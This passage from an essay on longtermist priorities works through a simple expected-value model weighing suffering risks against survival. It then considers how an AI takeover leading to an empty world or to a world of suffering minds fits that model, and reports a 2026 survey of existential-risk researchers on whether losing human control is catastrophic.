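The model can include suffering risks as part of the second factor. Suppose that 1 per cent of surviving futures are catastrophes worth −K, where 1 is now the value of the best feasible future, and that the rest achieve 10 per cent of that value, as before. Replacing every catastrophe with an empty future would add 0.8 × 0.01K, while guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × (0.099 − 0.01K). The first gain is larger once K exceeds about 2. Survival becomes bad on average once K exceeds 9.9, compared with 99 for programme A, because the non-catastrophic futures are now worth only a tenth as much. So anyone who shares MacAskill's low expectations of ordinary survival has more reason to worry about suffering risks, even if K is fairly modest. That doesn't mean they should work on them, since eliminating a 1 per cent risk may be no easier than eliminating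 a 20 per cent one.

How well the model fits AI takeover depends on what kind of world the AI creates. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failure to survive as anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value. A takeover that leads to an empty world fits this definition. If the takeover instead leads to a world full of minds in pain, it does not fit, and preventing it is worth much more than the model implies.

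The same boundary caused difficulty in a February 2026 survey of 59 people working on existential risk, which was connected with a summit on the subject. Several respondents distinguished extinction from the permanent loss of human control, and said that losing control need not be an existential catastrophe if human values still shaped the future. Someone whose first concern is suffering would ask which human values, since 80,000 Hours describes humanity at present as almost completely insensitive to the welfare of other animals.
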